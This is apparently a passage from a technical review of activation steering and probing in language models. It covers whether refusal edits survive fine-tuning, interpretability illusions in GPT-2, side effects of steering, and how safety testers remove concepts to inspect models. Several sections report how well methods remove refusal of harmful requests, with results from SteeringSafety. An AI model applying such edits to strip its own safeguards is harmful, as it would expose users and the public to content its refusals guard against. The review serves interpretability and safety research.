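| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

On average, the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2 per cent after RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this difference doesn't show that RLHF itself preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues think that edits fade when they conflict with the training data. An edit that shortened answers mostly fits this explanation. It kept 73 per cent of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, and little in the data conflicted with brevity. But SOLAR's answers returned to their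 original length, so conflict with the data can't easily explain every case.

Refusal returned after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the change to the weights. Glass and colleagues infer that fine-tuning bypassed the edit instead of undoing it. However, fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so we should expect a small reversal however refusal returns. The new weights might produce refusal along other directions, or write along d again in response to different inputs. Glass and colleagues did not test whether d still controls refusal after fine-tuning. Projecting d out of the fine-tuned model's activations would help distinguish the two explanations, since refusal should fall again only if it still depends on d.

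## Whether the direction that predicts a concept is the one the model uses

A probe trained on the fine-tuned models might still predict refusal perfectly from the old refusal direction, even if later layers no longer used that direction. A direction can predict a concept without the model using it, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text, but the later layers compute the next word from the second alone. A probe on the first number predicts formality perfectly, yet changing that number has no effect on the next word. We should expect unused information like this in a residual stream, because later layers need not erase what earlier layers wrote. If the second number also tends to be higher in formal text, the model's word choice will correlate with the probe's output even though the model doesn't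 use the number the probe reads.

Suppose the later layers give an apology the score x₁ + 3x₂, and x₂ is 0 on every text the model processes. Whether the model apologises then depends only on x₁. But adding (0, 1) to the activation raises the score by 3, as much as adding (3, 0) does. Gradient descent could easily find (0, 1), which would be an effective steering vector even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Projecting the direction out would not change the activations, because x₂ is already 0.

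### Removing a concept to see whether the model uses it

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. For example, they removed part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on word prediction. They found that a probe could easily read a property that was not important for the model's main task.

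The test assumes that the change in behaviour measures how useful the information was. But an edit can also damage a model in other ways, especially if it deletes hundreds of dimensions, as iterative nullspace projection can. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two checks that Elazar and colleagues made for such damage: whether further training restored the model's performance, and how far the edit shifted its probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

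Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised another objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). A probe will use any feature that helps predict the concept, so removing its direction also removes part of the correlated features. Suppose one number records whether a review is positive and another whether it contains exclamation marks, and both are equally good, noisy clues to the reviewer's opinion. The best linear probe weights them equally, and projecting out its direction, (0.71, 0.71), turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which also deletes the record of the exclamation marks. If the model then stops using exclamation marks, a researcher might wrongly conclude that its punctuation depends on sentiment. Kumar and colleagues found that a probe gave some weight to other features even in the set-up most favourable to using only the concept's own.

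Removing a probe's direction can also change too little. In an informal experiment on a 48-layer GPT-2 model, a researcher trained a linear classifier halfway up the network to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, then projected out its direction. A new classifier was still about 90 per cent accurate, down from 95, and the model's text hardly changed. Removing another direction, trained to make classifiers fail, reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The classifier's direction separated the two groups of sentences cleanly, but the gap between them was larger along the more effective direction.

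The corrected result is easier to explain than the original one, because projecting out the probe's direction also left most of the gap in place in the two-number example of a probe and a difference in means. So when removing a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the concept. The experiment is weak evidence about gender because it relied on a few sample completions. In a smaller model, the more effective direction also harmed text on unrelated subjects.

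### Measures that separate correlation from control

Guerner and colleagues show that correlation between concepts can make a correct edit look like a failure. Suppose a model writes "goes" 70 per cent of the time and "walk" 30 per cent, and never writes "go" or "walks". One value in its activation records singular or plural, and another records the verb. Deleting the first value is the right way to erase grammatical number. But the verb alone still reveals whether the word is singular, so the measured information about grammatical number stays at the full 0.88 bits. An edit could bring this measurement to zero only by deleting the verb too.

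They break the correlation by taking the component along the concept's direction from one text and the rest of the activation from another, then having the model predict a word from the sum. An activation for "walk" now receives the singular component 70 per cent of the time, and in those cases the model writes "walks". Knowing the verb no longer helps to predict its grammatical number, so the measure correctly falls to zero.

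They use these mixed activations to define four scores, for which 1 is ideal:

- Erasure is the share of information about the concept that disappears from the rest of the activation.
- Encapsulation is the share of that information that the concept's component carries by itself.
- Containment is high if the component carries little other information about the next word.
- Stability is the share of other information about the next word that survives in the rest of the activation.

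They then tested the directions that LEACE finds:

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Adjective gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Stability can exceed 1 because it compares mixed activations with natural ones. For verb number, the direction carried only about half of the information about number. Yet when Guerner and colleagues replaced that component with one from a singular or plural context, the model preferred the matching verb form almost as often as the unedited model prefers the correct one. A direction can therefore be used to control a concept even if it holds only part of the information about it. The same edit failed for French gender, which they attribute to the weaker French model. Their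 measures use the activation from which the model predicts its next word, so the results don't show how the middle layers use a concept.

### An edit that opens a dormant path

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another prompt. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length one gives

h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

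*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this edit can still produce the kind of artificial effect in the apology example, even though it sets the component along v to a value that the model itself produced. If v is the sum of a direction that only predicts a concept, like the formality direction, and one that only controls an output, like the apology direction, v can appear to do both.

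Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x. It computes three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The third carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) works as follows:

1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
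2. Their components along v are 3.54 and 0.71. The difference of 2.83 comes entirely from the first number.
3. Adding 2.83v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

Patching the first or second number alone would have left the output at 1. In the combined edit, variation in a number that the network ignores switches on a number that is normally off.

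Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John in which the model has to give the name that isn't repeated. To do this, the model passes on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used gradient descent to find one direction for this signal inside the layer 8 feed-forward block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

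| What they patched | Inside the feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the block, the ignored part of the direction is the part that the block's output matrix discards. In the residual stream, it is the part that three attention heads that use the signal cannot read. Most of the effect inside the block depended on the ignored part, which cannot affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. They consider the residual stream safer for such edits because all influence from earlier parts of the model on that token's later processing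 has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), is supposed to be the faithful one, but part of it also has no effect on the output, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 moves the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

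This calculation leaves the shortened direction unscaled. Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length one, which preserves its full effect. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect when shortened and rescaled, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction the faithful one, but they say that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix separate parts of the model.

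Wu and colleagues' case against the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch inside the block changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share the signal, so a part is important if patching it consistently removes about half of the gap, even if that can't change the answer alone.

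Neither dispute affects the comparison with patching the whole block, which made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The block evidently wasn't passing on the signal that one direction within it seemed to carry. It's also possible that the block normally carries two copies of the signal whose effects cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

### Many vectors with nearly the same effect

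Even in the residual stream, a vector's success doesn't identify it as the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a version of this for a researcher who can observe and edit activations at a single layer. Let J be the Jacobian of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. Steering with αv changes the scores by about αJv. If J has any direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

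J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ would also do, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

The theorem holds only where the linear approximation does, and J changes from one prompt to another. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if v₀ has no effect on the model for any prompt. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream after layer 8 that do not affect any later part of the model, and found none. Exact equivalence may therefore be rare, and approximate equivalence has to be tested experimentally.

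Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and compared the resulting text with text from the original vector. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

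The new vector still contains all of the old one, so this shows that steering still works when an unrelated vector is added, not that an unrelated direction would work as well by itself. The test also compares two steered outputs, so two vectors that both had little effect on the trait would pass. The added vector may also have been small relative to the steering vector, since its length was always one.

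When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector v, adding it moved Qwen's output scores about as far as the original steering had, for example by 41 compared with 44 for formality. The paper emphasises that these shifts were smaller than the distance between the effects of the steering vector and a random vector. But geometry alone predicts this, because the distance from v to v plus a perpendicular vector of equal length is |v|, while the distance from v to an unrelated vector of that length is about √2|v|. The expected ratio is 0.71, and the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68. The experiment shows that many vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that the model treats them as equivalent.

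### What a model reports and what it does

A concept may also have different directions for different outputs. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk. They applied each steering vector at the same layers and strength both when the model answered personality questionnaires and when it played two gambling games. In one game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon. Each further step offers more reward but risks losing it.

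They built vectors from four kinds of material and measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average effect.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 (two questionnaires) |
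| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as more willing to take risks, but showed no clear effect on behaviour in any of the 40 tests. The instruction vectors seemed to affect both, but only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed their overlap with twelve directions for features such as large quantities and the wording of the task. These vectors therefore seem to have worked largely by making the models pick bigger numbers.

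The directions for self-report and behaviour were also nearly at right angles. Removing the overlap between them left 92 to 102 per cent of their effects. In another experiment, the team added a behaviour vector to a reversed self-report vector, and reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that a vector that changes what a model reports about itself may not change what it does. It is weaker evidence that the model has separate directions for reported and actual risk-taking. The vectors from the models' own choices kept only 7 per cent of their effect on the other game, so they probably represent something specific to each game. These models may have no general direction for risky behaviour, or the nine methods may have failed to find it.

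### What steering implies about prompts

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) warn that if a steering vector makes a model behave badly, it does not follow that some prompt could too. A model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous activation space. Adding a steering vector will almost certainly produce an activation that is not one of these points. They prove this for difference-in-means vectors, for almost every random choice of the model's initial weights. Even a vector designed to match a prompt's activation at one token will fail to match it at the next.

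The conclusion about activations is sound, but it implies little about behaviour. Even a vector too small to change a single word would move the activation away from every point that a prompt can reach. Any conclusion about behaviour depends on whether a prompt can produce an activation close enough to the steered one to have the same effect, which Mishra and colleagues do not establish.

Their experiments on three models with up to about a billion parameters are more informative. The natural activation nearest to a steered one usually came from the original prompt, which doesn't produce the steered behaviour. As they added worked examples to the prompt, up to 64, the model eventually behaved much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A prompt and a steering vector can thus produce similar behaviour in different ways, so success with one doesn't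 show whether the other will work.

### Tests that make a causal claim credible

A researcher who claims that a model uses a direction should first show that the direction tracks the concept when correlated features vary independently. For sentiment, the test could include positive reviews without exclamation marks and negative reviews with them. Removing the direction should then weaken the behaviour, and replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from another natural input should change the behaviour to match that input. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, as it did inside GPT-2's feed-forward block, the edit has probably activated a normally dormant path.

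Tracing the direction through the model provides evidence that output tests can't. Makelov and colleagues traced their residual-stream direction and found that the attention heads known to produce the name-order signal write along it. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the heads that use the signal are most sensitive. Tracing requires more than the single-layer access that Venkatesh and Kurapath assume.

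Researchers can also test an account of how the model solves a task. Suppose they think a model adds three numbers by first adding two of them, and that a certain direction holds this intermediate sum. They run the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 7, then replace the first problem's intermediate sum with the second's. If they are right, the model should answer 10, the sum of 6 and 4. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the agreement between the model and such an account after matching edits to both. Researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of inputs. A high score is better evidence than a successful steering vector because each edit is checked against a particular predicted answer. But gradient descent can search for directions that score well, so researchers should run the same search on a model with random weights and check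 that it doesn't find any.

The direction in GPT-2's residual stream has the best support of any in these studies, but it controls a narrow task in a very small model. Most steering vectors for broad traits such as honesty or risk-taking have passed only the behavioural tests.

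## Whether steering changes only the intended behaviour

Even a vector that passes those tests may change behaviours other than the intended one. These side effects can have several causes, and each remedy addresses only some of them.

### Why a push along one direction spreads

The simplest cause of unintended changes is overlap between directions. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5 along one also adds 1.5 along the other. Unrelated directions overlap far less. But Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that concept directions often form clusters, so steering towards a cluster shifts many concepts at once.

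Ordinary steering also adds the same vector at every token, even where no correction is needed. For example, a vector meant to reduce toxic language is still added while the model writes a soup recipe. The recipe has no toxicity to remove, but the vector can still disrupt other aspects of the output.

Large additions do a different kind of damage. If an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it, the sum has length 51. Normalisation then shrinks the original contents to about a fifth of their former size before they reach the next layer. The sum may also lie well outside the range of ordinary activations, which is why setting the strength by basins can help. On Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that plain addition strong enough to succeed 30 to 40 per cent of the time lowered performance on other tasks by 10 to 20 per cent.

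Some side effects come from the behaviours themselves. A terse answer has little room for worked examples, and no better vector would change that.

### Measuring 67 behaviours against one another

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as citing sources, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of negative and positive strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They picked five strengths from that range and had the model answer each of 96 prompts four times at each strength, for about 128,000 answers per model. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions.

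A larger model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the team fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength and multiplied its slope by the width of the strength range. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry gives the change in the column behaviour's score as the row behaviour's vector goes from its most negative usable strength to its most positive.

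| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that the vectors could reliably steer | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Side effects are therefore common, but most are small. Effects larger than half a point occurred in about 2 per cent of all tested pairs in the smallest model and 11 per cent in the other two. Each effect is the change across the whole range of steering strengths, so steering one way from the unedited model would typically produce about half of it. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance of the model does not explain the significant effects.

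One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that make a model volunteer suggestions also tend to make it give examples and explain more, while others do the reverse and make it terse. The way the team defined the behaviours doesn't fully explain this. Pairs that almost never occur together in ordinary answers were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs. Removing the pattern also left about half of the significant effects largely intact.

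The effects of steering one behaviour on another are often asymmetric. When steering each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Steering behaviour A can affect behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. No symmetric measure of similarity between their steering vectors, such as cosine, can predict this difference. It can arise even in a linear model if the direction that steers a behaviour differs from the one that later layers read. For example, suppose A's steering vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. If later layers read A along (1, −1) and B along (0.6, 0.8), steering with A's vector raises B by 0.6, but steering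 with B's vector changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

### How well the side effects can be forecast

Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit, and only 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23 per cent. A lower cosine with the refusal direction didn't correlate with a smaller effect on refusal either. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* had attributed changes in jailbreak resistance to overlap with the refusal direction. The two results don't directly conflict, because Ong and colleagues measured refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts, not under jailbreak attacks.

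Their own forecast treats steering and reading as separate. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they learn a matrix W that predicts an activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steering layer. They also train a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering with v is

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

so it needs no steered text at all. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the model and on which behaviours the team held out. Raw cosine managed 0.14 to 0.28.

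Among the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Raw cosine got 66 to 75 per cent on its own top tenth, which was not a statistically significant difference from the forecast. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

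The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The tenth of pairs it flagged contained only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest measured effects, about twice what random flagging would catch. Flagging half of the pairs caught 62 to 69 per cent. A tester could use the forecast to decide what to check first, but not to declare a vector safe. A behaviour's general sensitivity to steering predicts the size of an effect better, but measuring that sensitivity requires steering the model many times.

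These results all depend on a language model's scores. Scores from a second model, from another family, agreed closely with the first model's (a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers it rescored). The support from human ratings is weaker. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, and agreement met the standard the team had set for only four of them.

### Side effects on safety behaviours

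Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, looked specifically at safety. They steered three models to stop refusing harmful requests, to invent fewer facts and to show less bias, and measured each edit's effect on 18 datasets. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. Entanglement is the typical change on the datasets outside the target:

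entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for the two larger models, so higher is better. A negative value means the edit made the target behaviour worse.

| Method | Removing refusal: Llama-3.1-8B | Removing refusal: Qwen-2.5-7B | Less hallucination: Llama | Less hallucination: Qwen | Less bias: Llama | Less bias: Qwen |
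|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, projected out | 6.70 | 4.62 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| The same, with a non-zero neutral value | 7.91 | 9.68 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| Principal component, added at one layer | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| Principal component, added across layers | −0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

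The high ratios of effectiveness to entanglement for bias are misleading. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves, while entanglement is the raw change in other scores, and the models already scored well on bias. An edit that raises a score from 90 to 92 per cent closes 20 per cent of the gap. If other scores typically move by 4 points, the ratio is 5, even though the side effects are twice as large as the gain. Removing refusal doesn't have this problem, because the unedited models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests, so compliance could rise by more than 95 percentage points.

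Averaging also hides concentrated damage. If the score on one of 16 other datasets falls by 40 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 10 points. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to prolong the conversation were the most vulnerable, and the worst edit degraded one of them by 76 per cent. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent.

The same edit can have quite different side effects in two models, so testing one gives little evidence about the other. Removing refusal made Llama much more biased and much worse at judging simple moral dilemmas, but barely affected Qwen on either. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Llama's political answers more right-leaning and those of the smaller Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition could explain such results, since the overlaps between concepts would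 differ between models.

A check that takes little compute prevented much of the unintended change in behaviour. By default, the team discarded any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the model's output probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, edits against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but their entanglement often more than doubled.

### Whether steering beats a prompt once damage counts

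AxBench counted only irrelevant or garbled answers as damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias, and responses to harmful and harmless requests. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Efficacy is how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.

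The table shows part of the trade-off for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. The figures are changes from the unsteered model on a two-point scale.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
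| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR steers at every layer with trained vectors whose strength varies from token to token. It expressed the concept more clearly than prompting did, but its answers were less relevant to the question. The difference-in-means vector achieved a third of prompting's gain and did more damage. Damage tended to be greater when the prompts were not in English. For RePS, the loss of relevance rose from 0.48 in English to an average of 0.82 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, so testing only in English can underestimate side effects.

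Yang and colleagues compare the methods' overall side effects by dividing the change in each of eleven measures by that measure's range and taking the unweighted average. A-PSR's average loss was 11 per cent of the range on the smaller model and 12 per cent on the larger. No activation method expressed the concept more clearly than prompting on either model without a larger average loss. Someone who needs the concept to be more prominent than a prompt can make it may still prefer A-PSR despite the larger loss.

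The result holds under most other weightings of the eleven measures. The team drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both efficacy and damage. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did so in at least 99.8 per cent of draws. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, prompting remained unbeaten in 89 per cent of draws for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. A user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage therefore has a modest chance of finding a steering method that beats prompting.

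However, changing the weights doesn't test whether the measures should be averaged at all. A method that reduced fluency to zero and left the other measures unchanged would lose only 0.09, less than A-PSR loses, although its text would be unusable. Improvements on one measure can also cancel damage on another. The comparison also favours prompting in two ways that no weighting can correct. The task itself suits prompting, as in AxBench, and all the single-layer methods had to steer at layer 20, although the best layer varies between concepts.

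### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering tries to avoid changing activations unnecessarily. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) builds on two such methods. CAST adds the vector only when the activation is sufficiently aligned with a direction that indicates the unwanted behaviour, and DSAS uses a probe to scale the vector up or down. When either method acts, it still changes every number in the activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that steering a whole block of activations is too coarse, because the block mixes helpful, irrelevant and harmful features.

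GAPS adds two gates that limit which numbers steering changes. The first permanently excludes numbers whose values don't reliably differ between, for example, toxic and non-toxic text. The second fits a bell curve to each remaining number's values in each kind of text, and allows steering only if the toxic curve is higher at the number's current value. If a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, GAPS changes it only when it is above 1.

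Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods while allowing perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, to rise by at most 5 per cent and the probability of the right answer on MMLU to fall by at most 3 per cent. On Gemma-3 4B, DSAS cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.52 to 3.52 per cent, and adding GAPS cut it to 0.48 per cent. With both, the MMLU probability fell from 0.586 to 0.569, nearly the most allowed, and perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54. The gain was smaller on Qwen-3 1.7B, where DSAS cut toxicity from 6.42 to 4.06 per cent and adding GAPS cut it to 2.32 per cent.

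GAPS was less effective at stopping the models from mentioning topics such as football or babies. On Gemma, mentions fell to 53 per cent of their original level, compared with 68 per cent for DSAS alone. The budget also covers only two kinds of damage, so a vector that weakened refusal or increased sycophancy could stay within it.

A gate helps only if it opens for the right prompts. Using a gate like CAST's, Siu and colleagues removed refusal as effectively as they had without the filter, and entanglement was close to the filtered version's. The gate worked less well for bias, because prompts about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so it opened too often. A gate also cannot remove side effects that occur while it is open. When Llama was steered conditionally against hallucination, it still became more biased and less reliable on moral questions, and it answered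 more harmful requests.

### Edits that spare other directions

Another approach is to project s, the direction of a concept that should stay the same, out of the steering direction v. This leaves a vector v' at right angles to s. If the cosine between v and s is 0.3, adding 5v' leaves the reading along s unchanged and adds 4.55 along v. Adding the full 5 along v takes an edit of length 5.24, which is 5 per cent longer than the original edit of 5v. With a cosine of 0.9, the edit would have to be 2.3 times as long as the original. Protecting a concept therefore takes a much longer edit when its direction is close to v, which is also when side effects are most likely.

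Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which making steering vectors perpendicular didn't eliminate interference between behaviours. The earlier two-number example shows one way this can happen. Removing the overlap with A's steering vector turns B's vector from (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). But later layers read A along (1, −1), not along A's steering vector, so the side effect on A grows from −0.2 to −0.8.

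Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, doesn't require a list of concepts to protect. It keeps the activation's length fixed, requires a chosen cosine with the target direction, and looks for the activation x that meets both conditions while minimising

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation. The matrix Σ records how strongly ordinary activations extend in each direction, so changes along heavily used directions cost more.

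For example, suppose steering must raise the first number in h = (0, 0.8, 0.6) to 0.6. A plain rotation towards the target shrinks the other two numbers in proportion and gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If squared changes to the second number get nine times the weight of squared changes to the third, (0.6, 0.73, 0.32) is better. It changes the third number more but halves the weighted sum of squared changes to the two non-target numbers.

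At the same rate of steering success, COAST was up to 20 per cent more accurate on other tasks than plain addition, and it used 0.9 to 4 per cent more computation. But Σ protects directions according to how strongly they appear in activations, not how much they affect behaviour. COAST would therefore give little protection against changes along directions like those of Cai and colleagues' vectors, despite their large effect on behaviour.

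*MidSteer* (2026) applies the same idea of least disturbance to replacing one concept with another. It proves that the standard edit for removing a behaviour, projecting out the difference in means around the average activation, is the special case of LEACE in which activations vary equally in every direction. When they don't, LEACE can erase the concept with a smaller change. Extending LEACE directly to replacement gives a two-way swap, which would turn dogs into cats as well as cats into dogs. *MidSteer* drops the reverse change, and it outperformed both ordinary steering and the two-way swap on language models and image generators. However, the method minimises the change in the activation, and later layers can turn a small change there into a large change in behaviour.

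Yang and colleagues didn't include GAPS, COAST or MidSteer among their 23 methods, so these newer edits haven't yet been compared with prompting on the same broad set of side effects.

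## What these limits mean for safety tests that remove or add a concept

Side effects are a bigger problem for a safety tester than for someone steering a chatbot, because the tester edits a model to learn about the unedited one and may mistake a side effect of the edit for a property of the original. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly wants to inspect activations in its safety work because more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

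### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 test scenarios, and in 14 after a tester removes the direction for some concept. The tester then makes random edits that change the activations by the same amount, to see how much of the increase could come from disturbing the model in general. The same comparison works when the tester adds a concept.

| Concept edit | Equal-sized random edits | What the tester may conclude | What else could explain it |
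|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | No similar change | The behaviour is sensitive to something along or near this direction | A related concept shares the direction, the edit blocks certain words, or it opens a path the model doesn't normally use |
| Behaviour changes | Similar change | Nothing about the concept | The concept matters, but general damage hides its effect |
| No change | No change | This edit doesn't noticeably affect this behaviour in these scenarios | Other directions or tokens carry the concept, the model has already used it, later layers compensate, or there are too few scenarios |
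| No change | Behaviour changes | The behaviour can change, but this edit doesn't change it overall | The random edits disturb the model more, or the concept's effect and the damage cancel out |

Comparing the concept edit with a handful of random edits is not enough. Even if the concept's direction were no more special than a random one, it would have the largest effect one time in six when compared with five random directions, and one time in 20 when compared with 19.

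Testers who project out a concept's direction also need a suitable control. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, an activation of length 72 typically has a component of only about 1 along a random direction. If its component along the concept's direction is 10, projecting out that direction changes the activation ten times as much as projecting out a random one. Almost any direction with a large component would seem unusually important by comparison. Subtracting a random vector of length 10 is a fairer control because it changes the activation by the same amount.

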